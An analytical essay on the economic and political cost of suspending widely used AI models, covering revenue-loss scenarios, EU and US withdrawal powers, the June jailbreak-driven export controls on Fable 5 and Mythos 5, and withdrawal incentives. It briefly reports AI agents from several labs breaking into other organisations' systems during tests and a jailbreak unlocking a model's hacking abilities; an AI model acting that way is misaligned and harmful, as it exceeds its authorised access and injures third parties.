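**Daily revenue.** Using the $16.96 billion in Anthropic's amended filing raises all three results by about 1 percent.

In A, one model brings in 40 percent of its maker's revenue, which is reasonable for a popular line. Kharazian reported that four model lines (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra) took 69.5 percent of spending in October. If the two companies split nearly all the spending evenly, and the four lines split their 69.5 percent evenly, each line would bring in about 35 percent of its maker's revenue. A flaw in only one version of a line would put less revenue at stake.

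**In C, total revenue is three times the provider's.** A few companies dominate the market. Vipra and Korinek (2024) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends to concentrate because training one has a very large fixed cost, while serving another customer costs little. In 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, had 69 percent of the market for generative AI.

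By some counts, the leader has since changed. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic at 55 percent of companies' API spending in 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier, with OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent. But The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in early 2026 and put OpenAI at about 56 percent of spending on models. Each firm has invested in the company it ranked first, and their definitions differ, since Menlo counted only API spending. The ranking is therefore less certain than the conclusion that one company takes about half of spending.

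By Menlo's market-share figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together sell about 1.7 times as much API access as Anthropic alone. Using that ratio instead of three would cut the loss in C from $28 billion to about $16 billion. Including consumer subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong, would raise the ratio, so three looks high but possible.

**The fallback share in B is 50 percent.** Many of Anthropic's customers already pay a competitor. In October, 44.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for any AI. So at least 28.6 percent of the businesses, or 64 percent of Anthropic's customers, paid both. *Anthropic's breakout month*, an earlier update by Kharazian, put the overlap at 16 percent of all businesses, up from 8 percent a year before. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey of large companies, 81 percent used three or more model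 families.

A company that pays two AI providers may still be unable to replace one with the other immediately. Kharazian suggested that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, with the company paying for both. If the engineers' model is suspended, the company already has a contract and a login for the sales team's model, but none of the engineers' software is connected to it.

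These figures also count firms, but the loss depends on dollars. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its sales. The average fallback in B therefore depends mostly on a few hundred companies, and no survey of typical firms can measure it. These companies have engineers who could manage a quick switch, but they also have the most to move. Financial Express reports that more than half of Anthropic's customers that spend over $100,000 a year use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025.

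In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June, and Kharazian thought support chatbots might explain the rise. Switching a chatbot to another model takes longer than switching a programmer, so the more companies spend on chatbots, the lower f will be in the first days of a suspension.

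**Rivals' spare capacity.** Competitors also need enough computers to serve the new customers. No company publishes how many it has idle, so the best available evidence is indirect. Anthropic told investors that its gross margin was 85 percent and that its compute margin, the share of revenue left after paying for all its computing, was more than 40 percent. Serving paying customers would then cost at most 15 percent of revenue, and all computing a little under 60 percent. On those figures, roughly three-quarters of its computing goes to something else, chiefly training and research.

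Suppose OpenAI divides its computers the same way and has to take on half of Anthropic's API business. Based on Menlo's market shares, its own API business would grow by almost 90 percent. Serving customers would need nearly half of its computers instead of a quarter, and research would lose about 30 percent of the computers it uses. A recovery of 50 percent in B is therefore physically possible, though OpenAI would have to interrupt training runs for three weeks, and engineers would need time to reassign the machines. OpenAI would have a good commercial reason to try, because some of the new customers would stay.

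Renting more computers at short notice would be harder. Companies have to book much of their computing capacity years in advance, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes intense competition for that capacity. One rival, SpaceXAI, may have room, since Kharazian credits it with an "immense" computing advantage. Only 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI in October, so most customers would be new to it.

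The computers a suspended provider had been using would still exist. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", as quoted by thezvi. If regulators suspended all its models, Anthropic would save little on computing. It could use the idle machines for research or let the cloud companies rent them to its rivals. Renting them out would raise f, but it would also help those rivals keep Anthropic's customers.

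**The fallback share in C is 10 percent.** If every leading provider were affected, users would have to switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. These already account for 19 percent of companies' AI usage but only 4 percent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. To absorb a tenth of the remaining 81 percent, their usage would need to grow by about 43 percent. Companies could probably add that capacity within 19 days by running open models on the computers left idle by the suspension, so 10 percent may be too low.

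Few firms are ready for it, however. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) estimated that in June only 5.8 percent of businesses that pay for AI used platforms that serve many models, which is Ramp's rough measure of open-model use. Of those, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The firms using these platforms spent about 23 times as much per employee on AI as the typical firm, so the recovery by value could be much higher than 5.8 percent. If recovery were 30 percent, the loss in C would be about $22 billion, or $13 billion with the lower revenue figure as well.

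If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a multiple of three means that the user who values the model most would pay five times the current price, because users' willingness to pay would be spread evenly between one and five times the price, which averages three. That is plausible for business customers, but nobody has measured it. The consumer multiple of at least 13 is a poor guide to theirs, since three-quarters of the people in the choice experiment had no paid subscription, and a user who pays nothing has an infinite multiple. Business customers pay for every request, so they have less surplus to lose per dollar.

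Two of the other methods suggest that C is too high. For the United States alone, 19 days without any AI would cost about $9 billion according to the choice experiment and about $6 billion according to the productivity calculation. These estimates can't be added together, because both count people who value AI for their work. If the United States accounts for half of the world's use (another assumption), the worldwide cost would be $12 billion to $18 billion, compared with $31 billion in C before any fallback. Both methods largely miss agents, which may explain part of the gap.

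### How far the results move

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the loss in billions of dollars.

| Change | A: one model | B: one provider | C: several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Users value the service at only what they pay | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| Users value it at 13 times what they pay | 2.7 | 23 | 122 |
| Fallbacks recover more (95%, 75%, 30%) | 0.2 | 2.6 | 22 |
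| Fallbacks recover less (70%, 25%, 0%) | 1.2 | 7.8 | 31 |

The multiple matters most, because the loss is proportional to it and the evidence allows a much wider range for it than for revenue. The fallback share matters a great deal in A, where raising it from 85 to 95 percent removes two-thirds of the loss, but much less in C, where the loss is already close to its maximum.

Baqaee and Farhi's work can be used to check the multiple and the fallback share together. The ratio of the loss to the revenue at stake over the 19 days is 0.45 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.7 for C. Under Hulten's theorem, the ratio would be 1. It should be below 1 for a single firm with close competitors and above 1 for a whole industry, which fits A and C. If OpenAI and Google are good substitutes for Anthropic, the ratio for B should also be below 1, which requires a fallback share above two-thirds when the multiple is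 three. At exactly two-thirds, the loss in B is $3.5 billion instead of $5.2 billion. But a company with about half the market is close to being a whole industry, so a ratio above 1 is also possible.

The switching cost, S, is added to the cost of lost work. If each of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 customers above $100,000 a year had one product to move and paid the high estimate of $69,000, S would be about $0.8 billion, adding 16 percent to B. If they averaged ten products each, S would exceed the cost of lost work. In A, customers stay with the same provider, and two engineer-days per customer at $800 a day would bring S to only $19 million. Thousands of smaller customers would increase S in all of these cases.

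### Why these losses do not compare with Boeing's

The $28 billion in scenario C and the roughly $20 billion that the 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing measure different things. The scenarios estimate the combined value that users and providers lose, much of which would never appear in anyone's accounts. Boeing's figure covers one company's costs for compensation and extra production, and leaves out what passengers lost.

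The provider's lost revenue is a closer match for Boeing's cost. In B, the provider loses all its sales for 19 days, or about $3.5 billion, no matter how well its customers manage with a rival's model. In A, it might lose almost nothing, because customers who switch to its other models keep paying it.

Compensation widens the difference, because Boeing covered much of the airlines' losses, while an AI provider might owe its users very little if its contracts limit its liability as CrowdStrike's did. Suspending every model could then cost the provider less than it costs its users, even though the groundings cost Boeing more than they cost the airlines.

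The closest aviation equivalent of the users' loss is the airlines' cost of roughly $9 billion in 2019, plus whatever passengers lost. But the airlines had 294 days to adjust, whereas a 19-day suspension would end while many firms were still testing their fallbacks.

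## The political price of suspending a model

An official who orders a suspension usually loses no money. The political price of a withdrawal is the opposition, blame and lost support that the decision-maker faces. Without this price, a government that pays no compensation would bear almost none of the cost C in the withdrawal rule and would suspend products too readily. If the political price leads officials to give the cost more weight than the harm, they will wait too long.

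### Who can order a withdrawal

Aviation regulators have a standing power to ground aircraft. Nobody has quite the same power over AI models.

| Who decides | Test | Means | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, for aircraft | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the type, or a safety emergency | Binding order, effective at once if urgent | Regular |
| European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Request to the provider, backed by fines | Information requests only |
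| US Commerce Department | National security | Licence requirement for foreign users | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| US states | Breach of state law | Demands and lawsuits over particular harms | California's demand to xAI |
| Provider | Its own judgement, within its contracts | Stops serving the model | Frequent |

The European Union comes closest to having the power to suspend a model. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's term for a foundation model) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before asking for milder measures, such as stronger safeguards, the Commission needs a formal evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step.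 The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any promises the provider offers there binding.

A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three percent of annual sales is 11 days' worth, but the Act uses the previous year's turnover, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the maximum fine would equal a few days of current sales at most.

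The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first information requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and more than 30 companies received questions about training data and copyright. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern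 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The US Commerce Department's power comes from export law, which governs who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg also saw the letter and found no reason in it beyond the laws it cited (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*).

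The department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, using a power that one export control expert said it had never used. Other experts doubted that the law covers a hosted model, because users access it remotely without receiving a copy. Anthropic complied and the department lifted the controls 18 days later, which left that question unresolved.

US state laws aimed at the largest models mainly require disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the California, New York and Illinois acts as transparency laws, under which developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A state attorney general can still use ordinary criminal and civil law against particular outputs, as California's did when he demanded that xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, stop the creation of fake sexualized images of minors. Such a demand can force a company to change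 a feature, but it rarely threatens the whole model.

The FAA Administrator can ground an aircraft type under a power that Congress granted long ago, using a published test, and airlines have 60 days to appeal. But a US official who wants to suspend a model must first find a legal tool, then defend that choice as well as the decision to suspend.

### Proposals for a standing power

Congress has several bills that would change this. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November.

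A company that defied an emergency order under that bill would pay up to $20 million a day, about 11 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began during an internal test.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give the government a similar power and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies.

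Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. Under it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge in Washington, DC, could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. If that had been the law in June, Lutnick's letter could not lawfully have suspended the models.

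Reporters described those thresholds as high, but they are lower next to the cost of a suspension. Losing all of one large provider's models for 19 days might cost users and the provider about $5 billion. A judge could find the test met and still order a suspension that cost more than the harm it prevented. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in a demanding test.

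### Users who want a model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected within hours. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a lost friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the next day that paying subscribers could keep it, and within a week all paying subscribers had it back. He conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and wrote that attachment to particular models seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technologies.

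OpenAI gave in to the users even though it had given them a newer model at no extra charge. An estimate of lost work would have put the cost of the change near zero, because the newer model replaced almost all the lost value on the first day. The users missed the old model's manner, which revenue and output do not measure.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for reasons other than safety, so bringing it back did not look reckless at the time. Later that month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. If a model's warmth harms some users, the people most attached to it may include those at greatest risk. In that case, the strongest opposition to withdrawing it for safety would come from the people the withdrawal was meant to protect.

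OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people. Some users protested again, but the company held to its decision. Six more months with alternatives available had reduced the number of objectors, but a provider that has to suspend a model immediately can't wait for that to happen.

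### Why the losers organize first

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a suspension costs 1,000 firms $100,000 each and prevents $500 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 100 million people. Society has a net gain of $400 million. Each firm has reason to pay a lawyer or call a senator, and may notice if other firms don't help. Each of the 100 million people gains $5, too little to justify spending an hour on lobbying.

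The people a withdrawal protects also don't know that it protected them. A company notices the same day if its chatbot stops working, but someone who would have lost money in a cyberattack that the withdrawal prevented has nothing to notice. The families of the 346 people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes became a powerful lobby, but they were not a group before the crashes.

Two days after the June directive, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts from firms including Nvidia and Adobe signed an open letter asking the administration to lift it. AI Village, a community of security specialists, helped draft the letter, according to its *On Fable and Export Controls*. Many signatories had a professional interest in the models, but they also made the public argument that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

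Large companies do not always oppose a withdrawal. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials about Fable 5 on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Their calls led to the suspension. Members of the public with the same worry would have struggled to reach a cabinet secretary overnight, so organized firms had the advantage both in opposing a suspension and in bringing one about.

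Campaign groups can speak for dispersed people, but they have less power to reward or punish officials. More than 30 public interest organizations warned the White House about Grok's weak safeguards months before it produced sexualized images of women and children, but federal agencies kept using it.

### Rivalry with China and the reaction of allies

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a country that restrains its own AI companies helps its rivals. Cowen (2026) argued in March, in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, that a government may be tempted to slow AI development but its enemies will not. President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". An official who suspends a leading model therefore risks blame for any lead that China gains, even if nobody can trace that lead to the suspension.

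In June the same rivalry with China helped bring about a suspension, because officials feared foreign military use and Chinese access. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that it was unclear how the White House had learned of any such access. The rivalry becomes a reason to withdraw a model if officials expect an adversary to copy or misuse it. The argument against restrictions is stronger when the suspected flaw, such as harmful advice to patients, has nothing to do with foreign users.

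Using export controls extended the political consequences to US allies. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, argued that a country dependent on others' technology could be unplugged overnight. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both and describes new calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Both politicians had their own reasons to make the point, but a model that Washington can switch off abroad is worth less to foreign buyers, and the US industry bears that loss.

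The leading AI models are American, so Europe would lose few sales if the European Commission recalled one, much as China lost no aircraft orders by grounding the MAX. But the recall would deprive European firms of tools they use and could provoke the US government. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

### Governments as customers

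A government that suspends a model its own services run on has to explain both why it relied on the model and why its offices have stopped working. The administration showed some sensitivity to this in June, when it let federal agencies resume using Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls.

The clearest argument that a government should suspend its own use of a model concerns Grok. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, proposed that federal agencies stop using Grok until xAI passed a full safety review. Grok had generated sexualized images of women and children without consent, which prompted investigations in several countries.

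The proposal needs no new law. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, requires agencies to reassess an AI system when new evidence of risk appears, and lets them suspend it if they cannot reduce the risk enough. Branch argues that this permission to suspend amounts to a duty in Grok's case, because the failures were foreseeable. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, publicly invited users to post their "unhinged" results in February 2025, and the company later claimed fixes that independent testers found incomplete. A suspension would be reversible and would not presume guilt.

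Branch anticipates three objections. He rejects the claim that a suspension would weaken the United States against its competitors, arguing that pausing one vendor is not a retreat from AI. He also rejects the charge of political censorship because, he says, agencies drop unreliable suppliers all the time. Other models have flaws too, but he thinks that does not excuse one that has crossed such a clear line.

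The case for suspension is weakest in linking the images to federal work. Members of the public made the images, mostly on Musk's social network and Grok's own app, and stopping an agency from using Grok to summarize documents would not have prevented any of them. Branch answers that a company that could not control this behaviour has not shown that it can control other behaviour. That is reasonable grounds for a review, but less clearly for requiring suspension first.

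Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by contrast, announced that Grok would join the Defense Department's networks, as part of a plan to put leading models on every classified and unclassified network. The same administration had little trouble giving up Claude, which several departments dropped within days of Trump's February order against Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but that a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's national security designation of the company in September. The treatment of Grok and Claude suggests that a supplier's relations with the government can matter more than how much the government depends on the product.

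### The argument over the June directive

The administration gave several reasons for the order that are not easy to reconcile. David Sacks blamed Amodei for refusing to fix the jailbreak. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another told FOX Business that the company's handling of the problem had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). According to that report, the government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI safeguards.

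People close to Anthropic give a different account. They say the government knew about the launch in advance and raised no objection, then telephoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June to demand that both models be removed within 90 minutes, without describing the threat. They deny that the company refused to fix a flaw. Both accounts could be partly true. According to several reports, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Officials who had already decided it was serious may have taken that as a refusal.

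The two sides also disagreed about how much danger the jailbreak added. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked only what a normal defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. But her reading fits Anthropic's later finding that smaller models could do the same work.

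Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. In his essay, published two days earlier, Amodei proposed that a regulator modelled on the FAA be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. He limited this power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and asked for protection against political favouritism. The company dropped automated research from the list in its October draft.

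The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the suspension itself as well as the procedure. He warned in The Free Press that such a move "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world", and thought it debatable how dangerous a partly jailbroken Fable 5 could be. He disclosed that he is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. His prediction has not held up so far, since Anthropic beat its revenue projection that quarter and released more models in the following months. A series of such orders would test it better than one that lasted 18 days.

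Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticized officials for deciding behind closed doors, based on a report the public could not read, and asked Congress for a proper framework. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* similarly criticized the ad hoc use of export controls. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared that AI companies would share less with the government if doing so could lead to an order like this one. That would make flaws harder to find early, when withdrawing a model is cheapest.

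A standing power with a published test would remove most of these complaints, which suggests that some of the political damage in June came from the improvised method. A law would not have settled the disagreement about the danger or prevented the anger of foreign users. The administration may also have gained from the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now be afraid to defy the White House.

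### What a general halt might do to share prices

Predictions of a stock market crash usually concern a halt to AI development rather than the suspension of a model. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of such a crash in May 2026 to protect his own investments and to predict how strong the political opposition to a pause would be.

McCluskey assumes that governments agree in late 2027 on a two-year pause from the start of 2028, enforced by an international agency. In this scenario, spending on training falls by 90 percent, AI progress slows to a fifth of its former speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent. After the pause, AI improves at half the rate it would have without regulation.

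| Group of companies | Value before ($tn) | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 8 | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | 22 | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Leading AI developers | 3 | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | 4 | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| All other companies | 35 | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total (S&P 500) | 72 | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The immediate fall is about $20 trillion. About a fifth of that falls on companies outside AI, and nearly all of this fifth comes from a brief panic that reverses within a year. The total fall ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 percent, depending on how central AI is assumed to be to growth and how much it is assumed to depend on new training. The length of the pause makes little difference: the fall is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. Most of the loss comes from slower growth afterwards.

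McCluskey's growth assumptions are extreme. He supposes that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect the economy to be growing by 30 percent a year by 2040, and AI revenue to reach $200 trillion, about twice the size of today's world economy. He presents this more as a guess about investors' beliefs than as his own forecast. The model also implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in value, more than 11 times the value of the whole index, and he does not reconcile this figure with the $20 trillion. The result is best read as a rough picture of what would happen if investors had priced in an AI boom and governments then stopped it.

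In the model of a pause, existing AI products stay on sale, and AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in the first year. Suspending one AI model instead removes a product people use now while development continues. Nobody has reason to expect slower growth across the industry, and users can switch to another model. The 19-day suspension of one popular model would cost an estimated $0.6 billion in lost use, and even the loss of every leading model would cost about $28 billion.

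A suspension could still move share prices sharply if investors took it as a sign of a general pause. McCluskey's figures imply that raising the chance of such a pause by one percentage point would take about $200 billion off the S&P 500, over 300 times the loss to users of the single model. He expected a general pause to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it, while voters worried about their jobs would press to keep it strong. An official who suspended one model would face pressure from investors to weaken the suspension but could expect little support from those voters, because removing a single model protects almost nobody's job.

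## Whether the price would deter a timely withdrawal

By the time anyone finds a serious flaw in a popular model, switching it off may cost so much that nobody does it until people have been hurt. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A model costs more to withdraw as more firms build on it.
2. The people who decide whether to withdraw it bear more of that cost than of the harm a flaw would do.
3. Early evidence of a flaw is ambiguous.
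4. So they wait, and the withdrawal comes late.

The steps match terms in the withdrawal threshold, bC/(aH), where C is the cost of stopping, H is the harm, and b and a are the decision-maker's shares of C and H. Growing dependence would raise C, and the threshold is higher still if the decision-maker bears a larger share of the cost than of the harm (b > a). Ambiguous evidence keeps p, the probability of a flaw, low for longer.

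### Dependence and the threshold

Suspending a popular model costs more than suspending an obscure one, but a popular model can also do more harm. The threshold for withdrawal depends on the ratio of the cost of suspension, C, to the harm, H, so it doesn't change if both grow in proportion, as they do when a fleet gets larger. Dependence on a model delays withdrawal only if it raises C faster than H.

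Whether the price would deter a timely withdrawal depends on the flaw. If a model sometimes gives nurses the wrong dose, a suspension costs more as more hospitals build the model into their systems, but the flaw also hurts more patients. If a model helps strangers write malware, the harm depends on how many attackers can reach it, and that number does not grow when another hospital connects its booking system. The cost of a suspension then keeps rising while the harm stays the same, so the case for stopping weakens every month. The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension was a misuse flaw of this kind.

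Customers also replace models quickly, which limits how deeply they can embed any one version. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A customer that changes versions twice a year has the tests and staff to do it again, and a suspension partly brings forward a switch it would have made anyway. But upgrading to the same company's newer model while the old one still runs is much easier than switching to another company.

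Open models could take over some of a withdrawn model's work. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers seem to use open models for cheap bulk work and pay more for the tasks that matter to them.

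A fallback makes a suspension cheaper, but the suspension prevents less harm if the fallback has the same flaw. Suppose a suspension costs $10 million because 90 percent of the work moves to a rival model, and the flaw would do $100 million of harm. If the rival doesn't have the flaw, the threshold probability of harm that justifies a suspension is 10 percent. If it does, 90 percent of the harm moves with the work, so the suspension prevents only $10 million of harm and the threshold rises to 100 percent. To prevent the rest, a regulator would have to suspend the rival too, and suspending all the leading models would cost far more.

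Anthropic's tests in June suggested that the Fable 5 jailbreak was such a case, since every other model it tried could write the same exploit. The problem may become more common as companies use their models to build the next ones. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors this process could copy flaws into future models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

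### Who pays and who decides

The provider bears a larger share of the cost if it has to suspend all of its models than if it suspends only one. In the 19-day estimates, suspending one model that brings in 40 percent of its maker's revenue would cost everyone, including the provider, about $0.6 billion. If 85 percent of that revenue moved to the company's other models, the provider would lose about $0.2 billion in sales, a third of the total. Suspending all of its models would cost about $5.2 billion in total, of which the provider would lose about $3.5 billion, or two-thirds.

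Sales lost during a suspension would reduce the provider's profit by almost as much. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic charges largely by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company had $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic would still owe them if it suspended a model.

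The next table divides the provider's share of the cost by its share of the harm, b/a. A result of 2 means the provider waits to withdraw the model until the flaw is twice as likely as it would need to be if everyone's losses counted.

| Share of the harm the provider pays for | One model suspended | All its models suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 33% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

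A provider that pays for a third of the harm would therefore withdraw a single model at about the right time, but would withdraw its whole range of models too late.

Liability law largely determines how much of the harm the provider bears. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that regulation should add to this liability, not replace it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

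This is partly because a company pays under this rule only if it was careless. While the evidence is ambiguous, waiting is easy to defend in court, so liability is weakest in the months when the decision to withdraw matters most. Victims also have to trace the harm to the model, and a bank robbed by a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used.

The company may also be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be so large that it could not get insurance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It has plenty of money for anything short of a catastrophe, with $131 billion in cash on hand according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

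Delaying a withdrawal can also damage a company's reputation. Amodei claims that caution already helps with recruitment. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. A withdrawal would show caution, but it would also show customers that a product they relied on was unsafe.

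For a listed company, the share price could matter more than the lost sales. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News. A 1 percent fall would cost shareholders $13 billion, more than twice the estimated loss to everyone from suspending all its models for 19 days. If executives expected a withdrawal to cause such a fall, b would be well above 1.

The only market evidence so far points the other way, but it is weak. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day it announced a delay in training its next model (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it (Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Investors might also react very differently to the loss of a current product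 than to a delay in a future one.

Outside investors can't easily punish Anthropic's executives for a costly withdrawal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so in practice the decision to withdraw a model rests mostly with people whose own wealth depends on the company.

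Government officials do not pay for customers' losses from a withdrawal, but they face political consequences. The Fable 5 suspension suggests that they can act quickly when they distrust the company and see a threat to national security.

### What the early evidence looks like

AI providers can investigate a suspected flaw much faster than aircraft makers can. The FAA's figures for the MAX implied about one malfunction in every 94 aircraft-years. An AI provider can run the same request thousands of times in an afternoon on identical copies of a model, and can often search its records for earlier failures.

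These records help only if somebody reads them. Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. When Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, they discovered that Claude had broken into three organizations.

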